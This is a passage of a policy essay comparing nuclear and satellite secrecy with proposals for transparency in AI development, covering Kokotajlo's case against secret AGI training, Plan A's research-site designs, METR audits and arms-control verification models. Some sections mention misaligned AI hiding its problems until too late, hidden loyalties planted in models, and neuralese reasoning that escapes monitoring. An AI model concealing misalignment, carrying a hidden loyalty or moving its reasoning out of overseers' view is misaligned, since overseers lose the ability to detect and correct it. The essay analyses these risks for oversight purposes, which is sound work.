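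The Soviet Union also needed more than information. In August 1945 it did not know where it would get its uranium. According to Holloway, the head of its project, Igor Kurchatov, thought that 100 tons of captured German uranium oxide saved a year in building the first reactor. The demonstration at Hiroshima mattered even more. In May 1945 Soviet leaders were considering a request for another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash program, which employed more than 600,000 people by 1951. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without espionage, though more slowly. They tested their first bomb in August 1949. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a study for the U.S. Air Force Academy, confirms that date from Russian publications.

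No one can separate the Smyth Report's contribution to the Soviet bomb from those of the spies, the uranium and Stalin's priorities, but the timing suggests it was a smaller factor than the others. Moscow had Fuchs's data before the report came out, and the order for a crash program followed the bombing so closely that the report can't have been the main reason for it.

### Declassifying a fact without explaining it

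Since World War II, American officials have declassified nuclear information one fact at a time. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions* lists these decisions and defines each as a policy change that makes a specific fact or concept unclassified. A single decision can declassify parts of many documents.

Many of the entries begin with "the fact that". In 2001, for example, officials declassified the fact that manufacturers use metal shafts called mandrels to form the rotors of gas centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it. Readers of the entry don't learn what the shafts are made of or how to keep a rotor from breaking at high speed. In 1979 officials released the fact that radiation from a fission explosion can compress and ignite separate fusion fuel in a hydrogen bomb, but said that any elaboration would remain classified.

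Such a boundary is easier to enforce than a general instruction to be careful. An engineer asked about hydrogen bombs can repeat the approved sentence and stop. But the boundary works only if the fact is much less useful than the explanation, and sometimes the fact is the valuable part, as it was at Hiroshima.

Officials have also been wary of releasing the list itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* says the department marked the 169-page eighth edition, from 2002, "Official Use Only". It became public only after the federation requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. Every item in it was already unclassified, but a collection can reveal more than its separate parts, as Tolman's committee had recognized in 1945.

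### The satellite agency that officially did not exist

American satellite reconnaissance was partly public at first. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted the existence of an Air Force project called SAMOS to be unclassified, but its operations and pictures to be secret. The Pentagon's public telephone directory for April 1961 listed the office in charge. That September the Kennedy administration created the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) to run the spy satellites of the Air Force and the CIA, and kept the new office's existence secret.

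The United States kept its spy satellites secret mainly for diplomatic reasons. Jeffrey Richelson (2008) explains in *Out of the Black* that the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, and President John F. Kennedy feared that Soviet leaders would feel compelled to attack the satellites too if the United States acknowledged them. This is one of the better arguments for hiding a program's existence, because it holds even if the rival's intelligence service knows about the program. The rival government may tolerate the program while it is unacknowledged but be unable to do so after a public announcement.

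The press reported the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) long before the government stopped treating it as secret. The New York Times mentioned the office briefly in 1971. In 1973 a congressional report disclosed it by accident, and the Washington Post published a long article. For some years the Pentagon's press office would confirm that the NRO existed if a reporter asked, but it stopped around 1980, even though the earlier stories were still available. Stansfield Turner, who had led American intelligence until 1981, still had to invent another name for the agency when he wrote about it in 1991.

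Some officials had opposed disclosure because they expected that disclosing one harmless fact would lead to disclosing harmful ones. Richard Helms, who ran the CIA until 1973, called this a "slippery slope". Others thought the secret did not meet the legal test for classification. By 1992 many more parts of the government used the satellites' products, and the Senate's intelligence committee also wanted disclosure.

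That September, the Department of Defense's very short *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1992) revealed the NRO's existence, mission, chain of command and address, and named its director and two deputies. It said that nothing else was declassified. The office's internal structure and its satellites that intercept signals stayed secret, as did the names of ordinary employees, whom the director told to keep acknowledging only their parent organizations, such as the Air Force.

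More disclosures followed slowly. From 1996 the office acknowledged its launches, because outsiders could already identify them from the launch site and orbit. In 2008 it acknowledged several ground stations that had been known for years. *Lifting the Veil on NRO Satellite Systems and Ground Stations* (Richelson, 2012) gives the dates when the main satellite programs ended and when the government released substantial information about them. For the five programs below, the interval ranged from 23 to 48 years.

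| Program | Purpose | Ended | Declassified | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORONA | Photographs of large areas | 1972 | 1995 | 23 years |
| HEXAGON | Detailed photographs of large areas | 1986 | 2011 | 25 years |
| GAMBIT | Close-up photographs | 1984 | 2011 | 27 years |
| POPPY | Interception of radar signals | 1977 | 2005 | 28 years |
| QUILL | One radar imaging test | 1964 | 2012 | 48 years |

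These figures measure how long the government kept information from the public, not from Moscow. In 1978 a former CIA employee, William Kampiles, sold a Soviet officer the manual for America's newest photographic satellite, the KH-11, even though the NRO was still officially secret. Insiders remained a danger after the government acknowledged the agency. In 2003 a jury convicted Brian Regan, who had worked at the NRO after it became public, of trying to sell secrets to Iraq and China.

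The clearest drawback of the 1992 announcement was that the NRO, once officially acknowledged, had to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. NRO officials had sought a broad exemption before the announcement and did not get it, but they later received a narrower one for files on their operations. A single request led the government to release the history of the QUILL program. No public evidence suggests that the announcement itself helped anyone copy or defeat a satellite, though the government might have classified any such evidence.

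### Publishing the size of a secret

Some disclosures go beyond existence and reveal a program's scale. One is the total of the American intelligence budget. A law passed in 2007 requires the director of national intelligence to publish the amount that Congress appropriates for the main intelligence program, and the Pentagon publishes a separate figure for military intelligence. According to ODNI's *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, the two came to US$101.1 billion in 2025. (ODNI is the director's office.)

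The breakdown stays classified. In April 2026 the office disclosed a request of US$81.9 billion for the main program in 2027, and ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) ruled out any further release of classified budget figures. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* gives a military total of US$50.0 billion and says that releasing it does not jeopardize any classified activity. (The administration uses "Department of War" for the Pentagon.)

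A change in the published total can still reveal something. Congress appropriated US$30.9 billion for military intelligence in 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026), so the 2027 request is about 62 percent larger. A foreign analyst can see that the Pentagon wants to do much more of something, or to buy something very expensive, but not what it is. The details have leaked only by other means. In 2013 the Washington Post published a breakdown by agency from documents that Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, had taken using his access to secret systems.

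The number of American nuclear warheads reveals more, because it directly describes a military capability, but it does not help anyone build a warhead. The Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) gives what appears to be the most recent official figure, 3,748 warheads in September 2023, down from a peak of 31,255 in 1967. The department argued that such openness supports efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

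The Obama administration's release of the nuclear stockpile's history told informed outsiders very little that was new. The Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* reports that the Federation's own estimate was only 13 warheads away from the official 5,112, an error of about a quarter of one percent. The Federation campaigns for disclosure, but anyone can check its comparison against the published numbers.

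Governments can stop this kind of openness at any time, because each year's stockpile count is new information that officials can withhold. The Pentagon could not make the NRO's existence secret again by declining to confirm it. The Federation of American Scientists' *2017 Nuclear Stockpile Total Declassified* explains that the Energy and Defense Departments must both approve each release, often after someone outside government has asked for it. The first Trump administration released the 2017 figure but then refused further releases for several years. The Biden administration resumed disclosure in 2021, refused later requests, and published again in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home* criticized one of those refusals.

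### The Genesis Mission

The closest American example in AI is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, according to *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unlike the Manhattan Project, the mission was announced in a press release when it began. The Department of Energy (2025) said the goal was to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

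The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), also makes the energy secretary responsible for building and running the American Science and Security Platform, the computing system at the center of the program. The secretary may appoint someone to manage daily operations, while the president's science adviser provides general leadership. The Institute for Law & AI writes that the platform is to link federal supercomputers, secure cloud networks, scientific AI models and automated laboratories. It will also combine open data with proprietary data and the results of federally funded research, according to Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025).

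The platform will therefore contain material that its owners want to keep secret. The order requires the platform to meet the rules on classification, supply chains and federal cybersecurity. Outside collaborators must pass vetting and comply with export controls before they can use its data, models and computers. These are general instructions to the department rather than a detailed security plan, and they do not settle which models will be classified. The Institute for Law & AI also wants the government to modernize its oversight of research that could be misused.

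The Genesis Mission is good evidence that a government can announce an AI program's purpose and leadership without publishing its contents, but it does not yet show that the contents will stay secret. The program is about a year old, and its stated aim is scientific discovery rather than AGI, so foreign spies may have had less reason to prioritize it.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

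After Fuchs gave the Soviet Union some of the most important secrets of the century, it still needed several years, new mines and an enormous workforce to build a bomb. A nuclear program could keep much of its lead after a partial leak, but one successful theft of an AI model's weights gives away the whole model. The nuclear record shows that publicity and secrecy can coexist, but not that the security common in past programs would be good enough for weights.

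The speed of AI research also weakens the comparison. The Smyth Report's rules allowed the release of some discoveries that a small group could repeat within a year. That would be far too permissive for AI, where a year's lead in methods is so valuable, and a government that borrowed the rule would have to shorten the period to a few weeks or months. But few AI secrets need to be kept for decades, unlike the satellite secrets. A training method may be safe to release before officials have finished a nuclear-style review of it.

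The most difficult difference is that the companies selling frontier AI models to the public decide much of what the world learns about them. No company sold atomic bombs in 1945, so the government could decide almost alone what to disclose about them.

Satellite photography programs have faced a milder version of this problem. In 1997 the NRO's director proposed releasing the pictures from two old satellite programs. Other officials objected, partly because the best images were sharper than anything the new commercial satellites would offer. A state AI program could use the same comparison to judge which of its models' capabilities were still worth keeping secret, but it would have to repeat it with every major commercial release.

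## The case for publishing the research and guarding only the weights

Some people who worry about losing control of AI would prefer openness as the default, whereas a state that declassifies one fact at a time has to justify each release. They would guard the weights and very little else, so that outsiders could read the code, follow the experiments and check a developer's claims about safety. This would reveal much more than a program's existence, including most of the training methods that RAND designed its insight security levels to protect.

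### Kokotajlo's argument against secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the objections to secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He leads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, a scenario of an AI race that ends in disaster. He guessed that companies usually announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first appeared internally. He expected company leaders to hide AGI for longer while they used it to automate their own research, because they would fear a public backlash, tougher competition and being shut down.

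Under that much secrecy, only a few dozen people would check whether the system was aligned, meaning that it pursued the goals its developers intended. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. A single missed warning could be catastrophic, because a capable but misaligned AI might hide the problem until nobody could fix it. Many of the decisions would be hard. For example, the group might have to decide whether to redesign a system so that people could monitor its thoughts, even though the redesign would take a long time, greatly reduce performance, and might not work.

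Bringing in the government would not necessarily help. Kokotajlo argues that even badly motivated project leaders would want to tell the president, because a president who already knows the secret will see a whistleblower as a traitor. The president could not evaluate the safety evidence alone, and each outside expert invited to help might leak the secret. The same problem would arise in a classified state program, where rules for keeping out spies also exclude most of the people who could find the program's mistakes.

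If the AI turned out to be aligned, the small group in charge would have unprecedented power. They could use it to take over the government, or merely to avoid a trial for reckless decisions they had made. Kokotajlo used to think the best protection was for good people to reach AGI first, but he now expects that even good people would be tempted to abuse that power.

He had also opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race and reward whoever cut the most corners. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China's leaders would find out about a secret American project even if the American public did not. He cites the Manhattan Project, which its managers hid from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The example only partly supports his conclusion, because the secrecy may have worked better against Germany,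 which had no spies in the project. A government may also learn that a rival has built something without learning how to build it.

In 2025, Kokotajlo proposed that AI companies' chief executives promise not to train AGI in secret. Companies would publish their best internal test scores once their models passed certain thresholds, but would not have to publish their training methods. They would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use, and publish a "safety case", a document explaining why they believe they are not endangering the public. Employees could criticize it publicly without permission. He estimated that these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the study of safety, while the weights stayed out of terrorists' hands.

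### Whether disclosure speeds up competitors

An online commenter objected that even these limited disclosures would greatly help competitors. Test scores and employees' remarks would point rivals toward the right research and help them attract investment, and outside access would let them distill the models. These competitors included other American companies, which probably spy on each other less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project.

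In a note to the essay, Kokotajlo had already answered the objection as it applies to foreign governments. He thinks people exaggerate the harm, and that project leaders and the White House will be especially prone to this. In his view, China would mostly learn things that its spies and hackers had already discovered or that would not help it go faster, such as the reasons for thinking a system is safe. This answer is reasonable for a rival with a capable intelligence service, but it does little to address American competitors.

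Another participant replied that the important question for society is whether a closer race would make American companies spend less on safety, and whether that would outweigh the benefit of informing more people. They added that industry insiders and investors probably know most of what is happening already, while the public lacks sources credible enough to act on. The objector was sympathetic but worried that the most careful companies might end up helping the most reckless ones. Their disagreement depended mostly on how large the speedup would be, which they did not settle.

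### Four designs for an AI research site

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group published AI 2040: Plan A, a year-by-year account of how it would like the United States and China to handle advanced AI. In the plan, the two countries agree to slow down, put nearly all advanced chips in data centers that both can monitor, and delay superintelligence until about 2040. Kokotajlo told the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that AI projects should "basically publish everything" about how they train models, but keep customers' conversations private. The group puts the chance that governments adopt something like the plan at 5 to 20 percent.

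A supplement on transparency compares four designs. Its authors recommend total research transparency, the most open of them.

| Design | What leaves the research site | Who sees it | How the weights stay protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost all code, documents and experimental results | Everyone | No person can view them, and a limit on outgoing data slows theft |
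| Filtered transparency | Auditors' reports and whatever researchers remember | Both governments, and the public in redacted form | Research stays inside a guarded boundary |
| Algorithmic security | Finished models, but almost no information about the research | Researchers and auditors who live on site | People inside may not leave or communicate with the outside |
| Ban on large-scale AI research | Declarations of computing power and results of inspections | Governments | Nobody trains new frontier models, though existing ones still need guarding |

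Total research transparency relies on three databases. An opaque database holds the weights, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs, some training data and some training settings. No human, including the developer's staff, can look inside it. A transparent internal database holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI systems that do research. People inside the site's security boundary can read it directly. A public database records everything that enters or leaves the site.

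Anyone outside can request material from the internal database, but the site sends out only about one megabyte per second, so outsiders bid for priority in an auction. Whatever a buyer receives is also posted publicly online. Outsiders can rent computing power at the site and run the same kinds of experiments as company researchers, for example on a half-trained model. Companies still own the computers, and monitors from both governments make sure the logs are complete.

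Filtered transparency keeps the researchers, as well as the computers, inside a guarded boundary. Information can enter freely, but only finished models, auditors' reports and the researchers themselves come out. The researchers go home with what they have learned. The public can use the models but cannot examine all the evidence for their safety. The more the two governments remove from the reports, the less open this design is.

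Algorithmic security closes the remaining routes for leaks by keeping researchers and auditors on site. Even a redacted report is a risk, because someone could hide data in its wording. Outside governments would therefore have to trust what their auditors tell them, with little ability to check it. The ban avoids this problem because there is no large-scale research to conceal or reveal, and inspectors need only confirm that nobody is doing any.

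### How well the weights would stay locked up

In every design except the ban, the weights have to leave the research site, because separate data centers serve the models to customers. Those centers accept any request but release only verified model outputs. The research site's limit would be far too low for them, since they serve millions of customers. The connection between the two kinds of site must carry whole weight files quickly, so it needs strong protection of its own.

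Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote a small part of the plan, describes bandwidth so low that copying the weights over the network would take decades. The limit of one megabyte per second does not achieve that by itself. Someone who controlled the whole connection could copy 10 terabytes in 116 days. A thief who won 1 percent of the capacity at auction would need about 32 years to copy the same file, but only about three years for a one-terabyte model. The thief would also have to disguise the weights as ordinary research material, because a copy of everything goes online.

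Total research transparency would improve on present practice in one respect, because no researcher could hand over the weights, whereas RAND's SL3 still lets up to 20 people copy them. A spy would also have little reason to pay for methods that were already public.

Publishing those methods makes the guarded weights less valuable, though, because a rival with enough chips could train its own version. Plan A relies on joint control of chips to prevent this. Without that control, guarding the weights would delay a well-equipped rival by roughly the time it needed to train an equivalent model.

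### How much algorithmic progress would leak

The group estimates that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency, 47 percent under filtered transparency and 14 percent under algorithmic security. It calls these estimates "very rough." The group says its members are not security experts, and it would welcome forecasts from people who are, especially of how quickly the leaks would happen.

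The estimates depend on what kind of progress developers make. A researcher can explain a new network design or a better way of adjusting weights in a short document. Large collections of training data and practice tasks, and methods that only work on very large computers, are much harder to take out. This helps explain why a third of progress might stay inside even when almost all research is public. Under filtered transparency, nearly half still leaks, mainly because people remember what they worked on.

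Filtered transparency therefore prevents less than a third of the leaks that would happen under full publication, while giving up much of the outside scrutiny. Over a single year, this favors publication, but the difference grows quickly over a decade. The table shows how much a covert project would gain if it received the estimated share of algorithmic progress but discovered nothing itself. It assumes that algorithms keep improving at their historical pace, halving the computing power needed every eight months.

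| Design | Gain in effective computing power after 1 year | Gain after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 2 times | About 1,000 times |
| Filtered transparency | 1.6 times | About 130 times |
| Algorithmic security | 1.2 times | About 4 times |

In the scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, against 200 million in the whole world at the start of 2029. With a thousandfold gain, the project could do more than the whole world could in 2029, despite having 400 times less computing power. Kokotajlo's group recognizes this danger, and its main defense is to have few new methods to leak. The two countries would steer companies toward bigger training runs and away from better algorithms. The case for publication depends on that slowdown. A state that published everything while its researchers kept improving algorithms at full speed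 would be taking a much larger risk than the plan involves.

### Bad regulation or covert projects

The choice between the designs depends mainly on whether covert projects or poor regulation is the greater danger. Kokotajlo's group fears poor regulation more. Under the agreement, officials would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, which methods to ban and how much delay a safer design is worth. If the research were secret, the only experts with current knowledge would work for the companies the officials were regulating.

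Governments could invite academics and rival companies to review the evidence privately. Rivals have a good reason to report each other's reckless behavior, but they may all resist rules that would slow the whole industry, and the quality of the review would depend on whom the government chose. If the evidence is public, anyone can check it for mistakes, and judges can use it to decide whether a regulator has treated a company fairly.

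Publishing research would also change what companies want to invent. Today's models reason partly in readable text, which many researchers value because it lets people watch for signs of trouble. A company might gain an advantage by training models to think in a form that people cannot read, sometimes called "neuralese", and each company has a reason to explore this in case a competitor does it first. If companies published all their research, everyone would see such work begin and could copy the result, so no company would gain much by starting it. Confidential audits would leave more of the incentive in place, and a company that had invested in neuralese might try to persuade its auditors that the method was harmless.

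The group estimates a roughly 10 percent chance that a covert project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and a roughly 50 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or badly weaken by then. These estimates are consistent with the group's priorities, but they come from the people proposing the plan and assume that governments carry it out competently.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog questioned whether low odds of success would deter cheating. The reader argued that China could join the agreement and run a covert project anyway, because slowing American progress would benefit it even if the project failed. The argument has some merit, but the agreement would also slow China's own companies.

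The group's judgment would be hardest to defend if somebody discovered a way to train dangerous AI with very few chips. A covert project could then use a published idea without a large data center, and nobody could take the idea back. The judgment would also reverse if governments had failed to locate a large share of the world's chips, or if algorithmic security proved practical enough to protect most new methods without crippling safety research. If officials ignored good outside analysis, publication would reveal the methods without improving the rules.

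### Restricting the algorithms as well

Aschenbrenner and others who want a classified program would protect algorithms to preserve a national lead. They can cite RAND, which calls the challenge of protecting insights "not intractable". Kokotajlo's group thinks keeping algorithms from the most capable states would be "incredibly difficult", so it prefers to limit the invention of such algorithms.

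A critic in an online discussion of the plan wanted to restrict algorithms for a different reason, to slow everyone down. The critic feared that researchers who communicate freely would probably discover a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that rules about giant data centers would then come too late. The critic would allow only cleared researchers to learn advanced methods and would make sharing them a serious crime. Chinese officials and scientists would work inside American laboratories, and Americans would work inside Chinese ones. The critic cited American restrictions on publishing sensitive radar research as a precedent.

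Another participant asked how the arrangement would survive a breakthrough, since both governments would know the method and each could run powerful AI without the other knowing. The critic conceded that this would be very bad, but preferred it to worldwide publication because any delay gives people more time to find a solution.

One of the plan's authors replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to assess risks and safety cases. The author was open to the restrictions if governments had the political will and could reduce the harm. The critic's strongest point is that a state can publish secret research later but cannot undo publication. But secrecy leaves the decision of when to publish to officials whose judgment outsiders cannot check.

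### What openness can do about concentrated power

A company or government that trains an AI can give it a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to serve its users but favors its maker when the stakes are high. Kokotajlo's group thinks total research transparency would make this very difficult, because outsiders could follow a record of how the model acquired its values. The benefit would be greatest in a state-backed program, where the government might otherwise be both developer and overseer. However, the opaque database contains some of the training data, and a developer could try to hide the loyalty there. The public would have to rely on the two governments' monitors to notice.

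Published methods would also help other companies and countries catch up. The group sees this as a benefit, because several competing developers are less likely to dominate society than a single one. Aschenbrenner would consider it a failure, because he wants the United States and its allies to keep a lead large enough to slow down safely. The group and Aschenbrenner disagree about whether people should trust the leader with its advantage, as well as how easily methods leak.

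The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes broad public knowledge of how AI training works but suspects that the scenario it examines relies too much on transparency. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while in use. Everybody can see the research, but American and Chinese regulators disagree about whether it is safe. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other before agreeing to a ban. The critic objects that an agreement should have a procedure for settling such disputes, since publishing the evidence does not determine who decides how to respond.

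The critic is also alarmed by how much governments could learn about ordinary people. The plan would let them monitor most of the computing power that runs AI models, and only a small part of it would come with a guarantee that nobody keeps users' conversations. A government could therefore gain power over its citizens from a plan intended to limit such power. One of the plan's authors replied that the alternatives, apart from stopping AI development, were worse in terms of surveillance, and that the plan could work with much more private use. More private use would reduce the problem but would not stop a government from removing the privacy protections later.

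### Independent auditors as an alternative

Auditors can provide some outside scrutiny even if the research isn't published. A staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, described this work on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had spent months preparing its Frontier Risk Report on the danger that AI companies might lose control of their systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part.

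METR had to design its questions in advance and show that each was closely related to misalignment risk. It could ask whether a company's models reasoned in neuralese, and all four companies said theirs did not. It could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although an open question like that might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend of the METR employee compared the process to checking a building's security without its blueprints, by asking whether the owners knew of any unlocked doors.

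Companies could also redact what they had shared. For months only a small group at METR could see and discuss all of it, and outside colleagues raised new considerations once they could read the results. In METR's first exercise with an evaluator embedded in a company, only one employee had access, and he spent three weeks trying not to reveal anything to his manager.

The METR employee would prefer total research transparency, even though it would make much of METR's work less necessary. The employee expects governments and companies to reject it because it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the United States' lead over China. The realistic alternative is third-party auditing, preferably with more evaluators working inside the companies, where they can follow up on their findings instead of waiting for official answers.

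Auditing has an advantage over publication when the results are embarrassing. A company that must publish every experiment may avoid looking for bad behavior in its models, a problem Kokotajlo's group acknowledges. Confidential auditors could see such results without immediately exposing the company to public criticism, though someone would still need the power to act on what the auditors found.

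A state-backed program could use cleared auditors and keep its training methods classified. Hastings-Woodhouse makes a compatible proposal for a government AGI project, whose staff would have to report at regular intervals and at certain milestones. The project's own reports would be weaker evidence than an outside evaluator's, because staff might have reasons to play down a problem. Auditors would be more useful if they could choose their own questions, run their own tests, and take a serious disagreement to Congress without the project's permission.

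## What a declaration or an inspection reveals to a rival

Auditors with clearances can examine a classified AI program without telling anyone abroad what they found. A foreign rival wants evidence too, especially if the state has promised not to run a hidden program, but whatever convinces the rival may also help it attack or catch up. Research on arms control gives the clearest account of this transparency–security trade-off. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states engage in arms races when a deal would leave both sides better off. They argue that a deal must make cheating detectable without shifting the balance of power too far, and that often no level of inspection does both.

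### A deal without inspections

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret while another tries to find out. If "arming" means running an undeclared AI program, the model describes a non-secrecy pledge. The host is the state that makes the pledge, and the rival is the state that watches it. In each period the rival either offers the host a share of what they are disputing or resorts to conflict, which could mean an attack, sanctions or an arms race. The host then decides whether to invest in an undeclared program.

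Suppose the rival relies only on its own spies and satellites. A deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ*G*

The symbols have these meanings:

- **δ** is how much a benefit in the next period counts compared with the same benefit now.
- **λ** is the chance that an undeclared program succeeds within one period.
- **τ** is the chance that the rival detects an undeclared program that has not yet succeeded.
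- ***k*** is the cost of running the program for one period.
- ***S*** is how much better off the two states together are under the deal than under the punishment that follows a detected breach.
- ***G*** is how much more the host gets if its program succeeds than if the rival catches and punishes it.

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times the gain, minus the cost. The left side is what the host risks. The host loses the benefits of the deal if the program succeeds, because the rival then learns of it, or if the rival detects the program first.

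With δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, *k* = 0.1, *S* = 2 and *G* = 6, the temptation is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.44 and the left side is 0.18 + 1.62τ, so the deal requires τ to be at least 0.26/1.62, or about 0.16. A modest chance of detection is enough here because the host has a lot to lose and its program would probably take many periods to succeed. If the program were twice as likely to succeed in each period (λ = 0.2), the rival would need a detection probability of about 0.43.

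These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the speed of AI research matters. A period in the model is roughly the time the rival needs to react. If research accelerates, a hidden program can achieve more in that time, so the rival has to watch more closely. The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say a modest rate of false alarms would change little, but deals become harder to sustain as the rate rises. The rate could be high in AI because an ordinary commercial data center may look much like a secret one.

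### How leakage can break a deal with inspections

A host can raise τ by letting inspectors in. The first condition must still hold, with *S* and *G* recalculated for a rival that has seen inside. The deal must also meet a second condition:

1 + δ*W* − *k* + δ[λ*N* + (1 − λ)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

*W* is what the rival can expect from conflict if it exploits what the inspections revealed. *N* is what the host can expect once an undeclared program has succeeded, and *V* is what the host can expect if the deal collapses before then. The right side is the value of everything the two states have to share, which is 1 per period, or 10 in total when δ is 0.9.

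The left side adds the values of two ways of abandoning the deal. The rival could use its new knowledge to start a conflict, or the host could expel the inspectors and race openly. If the sum is greater than the total benefits of the deal, no division of those benefits will keep both states in it.

The table continues the example with *N* = 7 and *V* = 1. Without leakage, *W* is 7, so *S* and *G* are the same as before.

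| Leakage from inspections | Rival's value from conflict (*W*) | Host's value from conflict | Detection probability needed | Left side of second condition (limit 10) | Can a deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1 | 0.16 | 8.64 | Yes |
| Moderate | 8 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 9.54 | Yes |
| Severe | 8.6 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 10.08 | No |

When leakage is severe, the deal fails even if inspectors would catch every violation. Leakage also raises the detection probability a deal needs, because it improves the rival's alternative to agreeing. The rival then demands more, which leaves less to reward the host for complying.

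In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections leaked nothing, a deal would always be possible however tempting it was to cheat, because the host could allow more access until detection was good enough. They therefore attribute the rarity of arms control to the trade-off between detecting cheating and leaking information, rather than to distrust. But their result assumes that enough access will always make detection good enough, which is doubtful for software.

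Coe and Vaynman also prove that when there is no deal, the host keeps inspectors out even though everyone already knows it is arming, because openness would weaken it in a conflict. A state's refusal to open its AI laboratories is therefore poor evidence that they contain anything forbidden.

### Evidence from three arms races

Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to enter palaces where he lived. He had reason to worry, since the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and was helping his opponents. American officials mistook the obstruction for a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

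Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so ordinary spying could catch a violation. Aircraft limits were harder to verify because a factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers. Inspections might have solved this, but Britain opposed them. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and it feared that if inspectors revealed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard," France would stop relying on British protection.

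During the Cold War, the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964 but didn't agree on one, while the SALT I talks produced limits in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit the later success to better satellite surveillance. Another explanation is that the missiles had become easier to recognize. In the early 1960s, Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, but the military ones later moved into underground silos. Both explanations involve detection without inspectors, but the second suggests that a state can make detection easier by making permitted activities look different from forbidden ones.

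The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 needed inspectors because the missiles it covered traveled on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere," then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The final treaty gave inspectors narrower access. The banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). A sensor at the factory gate could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

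The three arms races account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries, so the trade-off was present in some very important cases. It is harder to say how often the trade-off was decisive, because every failed negotiation also had other causes, and Coe and Vaynman chose cases in which the records discuss inspections.

### Where AI falls among inspected technologies

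The model predicts trouble when inspectors cannot find a violation without seeing many other things. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies this to AI with two ideas from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look closely at a technology with low distinguishability, and if it is also highly integrated, they will learn a lot about other things when they do.

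Missiles in silos are easy to recognize and have few other uses, so they suit arms control well. Nuclear technology is harder to control, because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. But nuclear technology has so few uses that inspectors can examine it closely without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. By the 1970s, both armies and businesses depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one. This made satellites poorly suited to arms control, and repeated talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed.

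Military AI systems look even less promising. A military system may differ from a civilian one only in its software, and the technology is spreading through both armies and economies. Daley puts large training clusters in between, because they are easier to spot than software but the same cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military research.

A non-secrecy pledge is somewhat easier to check than a ban on military AI because it covers every frontier program, so inspectors do not have to separate military work from civilian work. They still have to tell frontier training from ordinary cloud computing.

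### What a rival learns from sites, power, chips and dates

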